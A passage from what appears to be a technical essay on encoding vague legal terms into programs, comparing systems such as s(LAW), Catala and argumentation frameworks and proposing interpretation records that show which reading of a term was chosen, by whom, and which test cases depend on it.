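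Someone still has to decide which readings are admissible. If the list included "within a month", the first case would no longer be settled. If it left out "within 72 hours", the program would report a definite breach in the second case. The readings may also share an assumption that fails in an unforeseen case. All six count time from discovery, so they cannot settle a case where nobody can say when the provider discovered the incident.

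Ten terms with three readings each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. A computer can easily work through 59,049 simple verdicts, but no person will read them, so the report should list the terms that matter instead of the combinations.

The program can often avoid testing most of the combinations. If the ten terms are in five unrelated clauses, two in each, it can test the clauses separately, which takes only 5 × 3² = 45 combinations. This doesn't work for a word that appears in several clauses and must have the same meaning in all of them. A solver can also search for two combinations with different verdicts, much as Z3 searches for edge cases, and stop when it has shown that there are none.

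### How s(LAW) returns several answers

*Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that returns different answers under different assumptions. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022), a survey of the field, cites the system as a language designed for legal ambiguity and official discretion.

The example is the allocation of secondary-school places in the Madrid region. One way to qualify is to live or work near the school, which normally means in the same educational district. The rules allow exceptions in cases of force majeure, an extraordinary event outside anyone's control, but do not list the events that count. Arias and colleagues represent this open term with two lines, which in simplified notation are:

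force_majeure ← not no_force_majeure

no_force_majeure ← not force_majeure

Here "not" means that the program has no support for the statement. If the program concludes force_majeure, the second line does not apply and the first line supports that conclusion. If it concludes no_force_majeure, the reverse is true. It must conclude exactly one of the two, because with neither, both lines would apply, and with both, neither statement would have any support. The program therefore has two consistent sets of conclusions, which logicians call stable models or answer sets.

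Student 3 comes from a large family and has the required English certificate, but has no sibling at the school and lives outside the district. When a user asks whether this student may have a place, s(LAW) returns "yes" with an explanation that includes the line "it is assumed that 'force_majeure' holds". If the user adds the condition that there is no force majeure, the program finds no model in which the student gets a place.

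The explanation is clear, but the verdict alone is misleading. The table of results gives the same "yes" to student 1, who qualifies without any assumption, and student 3, who qualifies only with one. Dovier and colleagues distinguish between brave reasoning, which requires a result to hold in at least one model, and cautious reasoning, which requires it to hold in all of them. Student 3 gets a place only under brave reasoning. An authority should use cautious reasoning before it issues a decision and brave reasoning to find out what is still possible. Arias and colleagues suggest comparing the models to find the missing information that would change the outcome.

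Student 4 also gets a "yes", because the program assumes that the student receives a minimum-income benefit and holds the English certificate, though neither fact is certain. The program uses the same wording for assumptions about facts and about the law, but different people have to resolve them. The student can send in a certificate, but only someone with authority can decide whether a flooded road counts as force majeure. A system for real applicants should label the two kinds of assumption separately.

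Dovier and colleagues use a related method for terms with more than two readings. In Italian law, how closely an object adheres to the victim's body helps distinguish robbery from theft by snatching. Their program allows several levels of adherence and produces a separate model for each. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's waist and her handbag, adding one line to the program removes the levels that don't fit. The owner of the notification policy could narrow "promptly" the same way. A ruling that a 54-hour notice was late would remove "within 72 hours" and leave the other two readings.

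The two groups disagree about the best way to search for models. s(LAW) works backwards from the question and examines only the relevant rules, which Arias and colleagues present as an advantage for large rule sets. Dovier and colleagues think this approach scales badly, and warn that it can return an answer even when the rules as a whole contradict each other. Whichever approach is faster, it seems wise to test the whole rule set for contradictions before using it to answer questions.

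### Arguing about a child's bicycle

Comparing verdicts treats every admissible reading as equally good. Argumentation systems let a program prefer one reading and show the reasons. Janeček and Sartor illustrate this with little Tom, who wants to ride his bicycle in a park that bans vehicles. The park officer's argument is:

1. If ordinary language counts bicycles as vehicles, "vehicle" in the rule should include bicycles.
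2. Ordinary language does count them, since a vehicle is anything that carries people.
3. Therefore "vehicle" includes bicycles, and Tom's bicycle is a vehicle.

The argument on Tom's side starts from the purpose of the rule:

1. If excluding children's bicycles from "vehicle" fits the rule's purpose, the word should exclude them.
2. It does fit, because families enjoy the park more and nobody else loses much peace or safety.
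3. Therefore Tom's bicycle is not a vehicle.

The program marks an argument "out" if an argument marked "in" attacks it, and "in" otherwise. An argument cannot attack a stronger one. Janeček and Sartor assume that Tom's argument from purpose is stronger than the officer's, so the officer's cannot attack it. Tom's argument is therefore in and the officer's is out. If the two were equally strong, each would attack the other, and the program would have two answers, one for each consistent way of marking them, as it does with the two lines about force majeure.

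The result therefore depends on which argument is stronger, which somebody has to specify. A builder can add a general priority, for example that purpose usually prevails over ordinary language, and support it with further arguments. The prompt recommended in the previous section puts ordinary meaning first, so it would probably keep Tom's bicycle out.

Earlier decisions can also determine which reason is stronger. Heydari and Leowald explain the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because its motor and speed endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation. That decision ranks danger above recreation. A motorized scooter presents the same danger, so a later court must call it a vehicle too. Only the recreational reason applies to a child's tricycle, so the court must not call it a vehicle. An ambulance has an emergency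 function, which no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way. A program that stores these rankings can therefore classify the scooter and the tricycle and refer the ambulance to a person.

In Janeček and Sartor's diagram, Tom's argument defeats the officer's whole argument, including the general claim that "vehicle" includes bicycles. If a builder copied the diagram literally, the officer would have no argument left against an adult's racing bike. Tom's argument should attack only the conclusion about his own bicycle.

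The same method could apply to "harm". Ordinary language supports counting emotional harm, but if the policy's stated purpose is to prevent fraud, that is a reason to exclude it. If the owner ranks purpose first, the provider that sent its notice after 54 hours is not in breach, but if she ranks ordinary language first, whether it is in breach still depends on how "promptly" is interpreted.

### Checking the frame around a judgment

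Heydari and Leowald propose a system that checks whether someone has considered everything a judgment requires, without checking the judgment itself. A language model translates legal rules into an extended version of Catala, and a small, fixed program called the kernel checks the result. The kernel can prove that the answer to a calculation, such as a filing deadline, follows from the formalized rules, but for an open term it checks only the structure of the analysis.

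One of their examples is whether an activity affects trade between US states enough for Congress to regulate it. They use five factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Lopez* (1995):

- whether the activity is economic
- whether the law requires a link to movement between states
- whether Congress made findings about the effect on trade
- whether the causal link is too weak
- whether the subject traditionally belongs to the states

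The language model marks each factor "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and has to write a justification. The kernel rejects the analysis if any factor is missing or out of order, or if the marks are inconsistent with one another. It does not check whether the marks are correct where the law is unsettled, such as on whether a new kind of activity is economic. Heydari and Leowald argue that precedent can make such questions verifiable. For example, the Supreme Court's decision in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) settled for other courts whether growing marijuana for personal medical use is economic.

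For "reasonable steps", the frame could require entries for the seriousness of the harm, the cost of doing more and what the provider knew at the time. The kernel would then detect when a reviewer had left out cost. But if it checked only that every entry was there, it would accept a review that marked all three "neutral" and repeated the same sentence beside each. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that their system does not guarantee the judgment or the correctness of the formalization.

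The frame can also contain an unstated choice. In their version of the *Lopez* test, a law fails if the activity is not economic, whatever the other factors show. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court expressly left open whether there is a categorical rule about noneconomic activity, so the kernel would be enforcing a debatable reading. The running example lists no factors for "reasonable steps", so the builder would have to choose them and the owner would have to approve them.

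The proposal is still theoretical. Heydari and Leowald have not compared it with other legal AI systems.

### How well language models write these devices

The most detailed evidence is about predicates, and it is mixed. Horner and colleagues compared the predicates that models wrote for the Australian telecommunications code with the 69 in an expert's version. With the basic prompt, OpenAI's o3 produced 84% of the expert's predicates, but only 62% of the predicates it wrote matched one of the expert's. GPT-4o produced 81% of the expert's predicates, and 73% of those it wrote matched. Some of the unmatched predicates were probably legitimate, because the expert had left out conditions in the text. The models also labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly.

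In another test, one model chose the predicates and a second wrote the rules. Changing the second model made little difference, so Horner and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from the choice of predicates. They also gave models a list of predicates from earlier clauses. The models reused more predicates, but often where those predicates did not belong. A reviewer should therefore check that each symbol keeps the same meaning throughout, and also look for concepts that have two names. The models are old, and the study did not test whether they leave a vague term open when they should.

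There is less evidence on interpretive rules, and it is less encouraging. Dovier and colleagues asked ChatGPT to encode the idea that an object adheres tightly to the victim's body. It wrote two rules: an object adheres tightly if the thief establishes control over it, and the thief establishes control over it if it physically adheres to the victim. Under these rules, any object that adheres at all adheres tightly, which removes the difference of degree that the law depends on. This is one example from an unspecified version of ChatGPT. A reviewer can find such mistakes by following a chain of rules back to the weakest fact that satisfies it.

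Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. Syntactically valid code can still get the law's exceptions wrong.

None of the studies described here measures how reliably models write named parameters, stored alternatives, argument graphs or frames for judgments. GPT-6's perfect score on tax forms suggests that a strong model can calculate with settled numbers, but the experiment didn't test whether it would keep an unsettled number as a separate, named parameter. s(LAW) doesn't use a language model, and Dovier and colleagues encoded their vague terms by hand.

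A builder who stores alternative readings doesn't need the model to write the code for them. The Alternatives element and the pair of lines for force majeure have a fixed form, so an ordinary program can generate them from a template. The model only has to suggest readings in plain English, which the owner can check before anything enters the formal rule.

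## Recording interpretive assumptions beside the formal rule

An interpretation record is an entry, kept with the formalization, that shows how one open term got its meaning and what else it could have meant. The rule owner who approved a reading will not always be available to explain it. Without a record, a new programmer who finds the line `notice_limit = 72 hours` a year later may not know whether a court set the number, a committee chose it or a model supplied it.

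### A record for "promptly"

Suppose a model proposed 72 hours in its first draft, and the provider's data-protection committee, which owns the policy, accepted the number. With invented details, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source words | "promptly notify users" (incident policy, version 4, first sentence) |
| Candidate readings | (a) within 24 hours of discovery; (b) within 72 hours of discovery; (c) within 72 hours of the start of the incident; (d) as soon as practicable |
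| Chosen reading | (b) |
| Reason | The security team needs up to two days to work out who is affected. Nobody can send a notice before discovering the incident. Under (d), a person would have to judge every notice. |
| Authority | Committee decision of 12 March 2026. The committee found no binding definition. |
| Who chose | The model proposed (b) and the committee approved it. |
| Dependent cases | In both cases, the user lost $5,000 and received notice 54 hours after discovery. Case 1: the provider discovered the incident as it began. No breach under (b), breach under (a). Case 2: the incident began 30 hours before discovery. No breach under (b), breach under (c). |
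| Reopen when | A court or regulator decides whether a notice was prompt, the committee amends the policy, or nobody can say when the provider discovered an incident. |

The entry begins with the policy's exact words because a paraphrase may already contain an interpretation. If it began with "the 72-hour notice duty", a reader could not tell that the policy gives no number. The entry includes the rejected readings to show that the words could be interpreted in more than one way. The reason for a reading and the authority for it need separate fields, because a reading can have one without the other. If nobody has approved the reading yet, the entry should record that, and the program should mark any verdict that depends on the reading as provisional.

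A reviewer can start by running the two dependent cases, which both return "no breach." When she changes the limit to 24 hours, the first case becomes a breach, as predicted in the record. Only the second case can test when the time limit starts to run.

Next she reads the reason, which explains why the committee rejected 24 hours. But two days is 48 hours, which is not among the candidates. The committee may have added a day for weekends, in which case it should write that down, or it may have accepted the model's number because that number was already there. The reviewer could not have raised this question from the formula alone.

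### What existing systems keep

Several of the systems below keep parts of such a record, but none keeps all of it. In a Catala program, each paragraph of law appears directly above the code that implements it. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) reports the argument that annotating a statute line by line allows a "local discussion" of its lawful interpretations. A lawyer and a programmer can have that discussion more easily with both texts on one screen.

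The arrangement still leaves choices unexplained. The main example in *Catala* is a US tax rule that exempts the profit on a home if the seller owned and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale. The code requires 730 days because a separate regulation always counts a year as 365 days for this purpose. The paper explains this in its prose, but the printed code contains only the number. A seller who owned a home for exactly 730 days, one of them a 29 February, would make a good dependent case, because the seller has the exemption under the regulation's reading but is a day short of two calendar years. The code also stores the periods of ownership and residence in separate lists because the two do not have to overlap, but a reader has to infer from the lists that this was a deliberate choice.

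Source tags can identify a document outside the paragraph being translated. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a system that decides questions such as whether an applicant meets a requirement for British citizenship. All three are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the system, so they have a commercial interest in its reputation. A language model writes the rules and cites a tag for each criterion, and a program looks up the tag and attaches the section and a direct quotation. If the model gives no valid tag, the system chooses the passage with the most similar meaning. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce a closely related but wrong clause.

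The tags are useful for showing who has authority over a rule. In one set of test cases, based on an act of Parliament and official guidance, applicants aged 65 or over do not need to pass the Life in the UK test. A correct tag would show which of the two sources contains the age, and therefore who could change it.

Splitting a rule into parts can also show what an interpretive choice affects. In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) have a model turn each provision into three parts: a condition for when it applies, a condition for complying with it, and its effect on other provisions. In the running example, leaving out emotional harm would change the first part, and the 72-hour limit would change the second.

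The same system may also encourage unrecorded choices. A second model scores the code on five criteria, one of which requires conditions to be concrete and answerable with yes or no, "avoiding vague vernacular". Replacing "promptly" with a number would raise that score even if no person had chosen the number.

One of the paper's examples seems to contain an unrecorded choice between two meanings of "at any time". Under South Korea's privacy law, an organisation that outsources data processing must disclose the details so that people can look them up at any time. An agency sent 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. A model reasoning in ordinary language found that the agency had complied. Code-as-Auditor checked whether the agency had disclosed the details in June 2020, and found a violation. "At any time" may well mean from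 the first day of outsourcing, but it could also mean at any hour once the details are public. The code contains only the value "Anytime", so a reader cannot tell from it that the verdict depends on which meaning is right.

Two other systems have the model write out more of its interpretation in English. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a single prompt has a version of ChatGPT-5 gather provisions related to Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation, combine them into a detailed rule, restate that as if-then rules and write code. Specialists then convert the code to PROLEG, a language for legal rules and exceptions. Legal experts can check the if-then rules without reading code.

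The model made several changes without pointing them out. A provision on consent lists one consideration "inter alia" (among others). The model dropped those words and treated the consideration as enough to show that consent was not freely given. It also added the phrase "without an EU legal mandate", which is not in the relevant text.

A third finding is harder to classify. The model narrowed "vital interest" to an interest essential for life or physical integrity, and the experts objected that property can be a vital interest too. But the model may have followed a source instead of inventing this restriction. The prompt had told it to consult the recitals in the regulation's introductory text, and Recital 46 refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person. If an entry beside the rule had quoted the source and given the rejected reading, the experts could have argued about the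 recital.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, come closest to listing assumptions. Their prompt has GPT-4.1 write down the "implicit facts" behind a traffic rule, describe the scene, write the code and explain it briefly. For a ban on overtaking in the oncoming lane where there is a solid white line, the model listed five facts. One is that using the oncoming lane means entering the lane for traffic in the opposite direction, and the code depends on this. Another is that the line prohibits crossing, but no condition in the code refers to crossing. The list does not show which facts affect a verdict.

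| System | Source | Chosen reading | Rejected readings | What the evaluation measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Catala* | Statute printed above the code | Only in the code | No | Whether law students could read the code; whether results matched an official benefits simulator |
| Simpson and colleagues | Tag and quotation for each criterion | Only in the rule | No | Correct answers about eligibility and other legal questions |
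| Kim and colleagues | Provision matched to its code | In the code and its checklist questions | No | Correct decisions about compliance |
| *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* | Articles and recitals | In the if-then rules | No | Kinds of mistake that experts found in one article |
| Zin and colleagues | Original rule printed with the output | Partly, in the implicit facts and explanation | No | Share of 20 traffic rules formalized correctly |

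The scores in these papers are therefore weak evidence about records of interpretive assumptions. Kim and colleagues report F1 scores, which account for both missed violations and false alarms, 3.1 to 12.3 points above competing methods. A system could earn such a score without explaining any of its interpretations. Zin and colleagues got 15 of their 20 rules right (75%) with the four-stage prompt and 12 (60%) with a prompt that asked for code alone and included 19 worked examples. The four-stage prompt may have helped the model translate, but Zin and colleagues did not test whether a reader could use the explanations to find a mistake.

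Simpson and colleagues report that their system gave the expected answer in all 225 of their main test cases. It ran on "gold-standard" rules prepared for the test, so the result shows only that the program executes rules faithfully. They acknowledge this limit and say that no independent human has reviewed the rules their model generates.

### Correct links and invented reasons

A link from a rule to its source clause shows where the rule came from, but not how the model interpreted the clause. A tag that links the 72-hour rule to the sentence containing "promptly" is correct, but it would be just as correct if the limit were 24 hours or a month, so checking the tag more carefully does not help.

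Adding a reason fills that gap only if the reason reflects how the model arrived at the formula, and it may not. The model could have picked 72 hours because the number often appears near mentions of data breaches in its training text, and then written that the limit "balances speed and accuracy". Simpson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached an answer, yet they trust its tags partly because the model that generated a rule "knows which source material it used". Their warning seems to apply to the tags too. A model can take a number from its training text and cite the nearest plausible clause, and the program that looks up the tag will still confirm that the clause exists.

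How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the reason. If the committee considers 72 hours and adopts it for its own reasons, the model's reason for choosing that number matters little. But a reviewer who has four hundred clauses and can examine only thirty will rely on the model's account of the rest. If that account lists emotional harm as covered and the formula leaves it out, she will unknowingly approve a rule that excludes it.

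### Changing an assumption to test it

The easiest check is for the reviewer to change the recorded assumption in the finished formal rule, run the case that depends on it, and see whether the verdict changes in the way recorded. If she changes 72 hours to 24 and the first case still gives "no breach", the verdict depends on some other line, perhaps a second 72 that the programmer typed into another clause.

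A reviewer can also test a recorded reason by changing the model's input. Suppose the recorded reason for excluding emotional harm is that the policy's stated purpose is to prevent fraud. The reviewer deletes the sentence about fraud from a copy of the policy and asks the model to formalize that copy. If the new draft still excludes emotional harm, the exclusion probably did not depend on the stated purpose.

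The original policy should go through the model several times first, because drafts can differ even when nothing has changed. In the PROLEG study, the same prompt and text sometimes produced a slightly different set of recitals and articles. An unchanged draft does not prove that the purpose was irrelevant, because the exclusion may have had two causes, either of which was enough alone. If emotional harm appears in the new draft, this shows that the sentence about fraud can affect the formula, though it may not have done so the first time.

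### Running the dependent case

The written account of a rule and the program that implements it can contradict each other for years without anyone noticing. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes an analysis of the electronic vote count in New South Wales, Australia. The law was ambiguous about which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same count. The official specification described one method in prose and a different one in pseudocode, an informal outline of the program. The certified software used the defective version, which changed the outcome of a council election.

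Testing the software on a small invented election in which two candidates win at the same time would probably have exposed the contradiction, provided that somebody had first worked out the right result from the prose. For an interpretation record, the rule owner should likewise write down the expected verdict before seeing the program's answer. The model should not supply that verdict, because it may repeat the misunderstanding it put into the formula.

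Test cases that depend on an interpretive assumption should stay in the test suite once they are approved. Aethis has subject experts write test cases with expected outcomes, and reruns them whenever anyone revises the rules. An expected outcome can be "undetermined", which suits an open predicate such as the one for "reasonable steps".

### What a second reader notices

Dependent cases test only recorded choices, and models leave out some assumptions even when told to list them, so a second reader has to look for the rest. *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) gives some idea of what such a reader will notice. In the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each turned the same 30 Canadian food-safety provisions into specifications in Gherkin, a format that describes software behaviour in "given", "when" and "then" steps. Ten software-engineering students reviewed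 the 60 specifications, with two students reviewing each one.

More than 90% of the ratings on each of five criteria were in the top two of five categories. But 64 of the students' 105 comments pointed to possible problems, so a high score evidently did not mean that the reviewer had found nothing wrong. Every rating for clarity was in the top two categories, but this should not reassure anyone worried about silent choices, because a specification that replaces a vague word with a number is clearer than the law.

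Under one provision, inspectors must determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model's specification required the liquid to be at 20 °C and had the system display a warning if it was not. Both reviewers objected to the warning, which is not in the law. The temperature requirement was a doubtful reading of the provision, but it looked like an ordinary step, and only one reviewer questioned it. That reviewer suggested that the inspector should calculate what the volume would be at 20 °C.

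Hassani and colleagues think omissions are more dangerous than inventions, because reviewers expect models to make things up and check for it. A missing requirement is harder to notice, and the software can pass all its tests without it. One example in their paper is a provision on whole eggs, which sets limits for bacteria and water and also requires the eggs to meet a standard in another regulation. Llama's specification does not mention that standard, and Claude's mentions it in the introduction but has no step that tests it. The paper prints the two specifications side by side for a different purpose, to illustrate whether each scenario tests one thing at a time.

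The study cannot show how many problems both reviewers missed, because it had no agreed set of correct specifications. The students also had no training in law, and nobody asked them to look for choices between readings.

People with legal training can still miss errors when they compare code with the law. In the *Catala* study, 18 law graduate students without programming experience read the tax rule beside its code, where the researchers had introduced an error by reversing a comparison. After a question-and-answer session, seven students were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Two of the seven had spotted the error, but the other five were ready to certify the reversed condition with the statute in front of them. This is a poor result for checking the rule, though it may be very encouraging, as the paper calls it, for learning to read code after a two-hour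 introduction. The group was small, and the students were French and reading American law.

A second reader does better to write their own version of the formal rule than to review the existing one. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* describes researchers who had no access to the program that calculates the benefit. They built their own version, met the officials who write the housing law, and found three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed. Similarly, the Catala team compared its program for French family benefits with an existing open-source one and found that the older program applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts from it.

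Few organisations can pay for a second version of everything. The second reader can instead take ten clauses, list the choices each one requires, and then open the record and compare its list with hers. If she reads the record first, she will tend to check the choices in it and miss the ones its author missed.

### When somebody settles the term

Suppose a court rules that the notice sent after 54 hours was late. That excludes a 72-hour limit but leaves other limits open, so the drafter should reopen the entry, add the ruling under "authority" and return the question to the committee. If the committee then chooses 48 hours, the verdict will change for notices sent more than 48 and up to 72 hours after discovery. The drafter can list past incidents in that range, but the committee and its lawyers decide whether the new limit applies to them.

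When an entry is revised, the old version should stay, with its dates and a link to the new one. Someone who complains about a notice from last spring needs to know which limit was in force then. Aethis keeps the old versions of its rules when new ones replace them, and it also records which version of the language model wrote each rule. Simpson and colleagues have not solved the problem that an unannounced change to the model could lead it to write wrong rules that still pass every existing test. A new model version is therefore a reason to reread the entries that only the model has approved.

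Changes outside the rule itself should sometimes reopen an entry. The 730 days in the tax example depend on a regulation that could change while the statute stays the same. A programmer may watch only the statute and miss the change unless the record names the regulation.

### Records too long to read

If the model writes three entries for each of a policy's 200 clauses, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each entry needs 20 hours. She will not do it, and the organisation will have a complete record that nobody has read. Models tend to produce long output like this. The food-safety specifications were on average almost twice as long as the provisions, even though they included no record of readings. At five implicit facts per traffic rule, 20 rules would come with 100 facts, many as harmless as the fact that drivers normally overtake by changing lanes.

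An entry can go into an appendix if nobody can construct a realistic case whose verdict depends on its interpretation. A word that has the same meaning in nine clauses needs only one entry, with a list of the clauses. Of the remaining entries, those that only the model has approved should come first, regardless of their order in the policy, starting with those where a mistake would be frequent, serious or invisible to the people it affects. For example, an entry that excludes emotional harm and that no person has approved belongs at the top of the first page.
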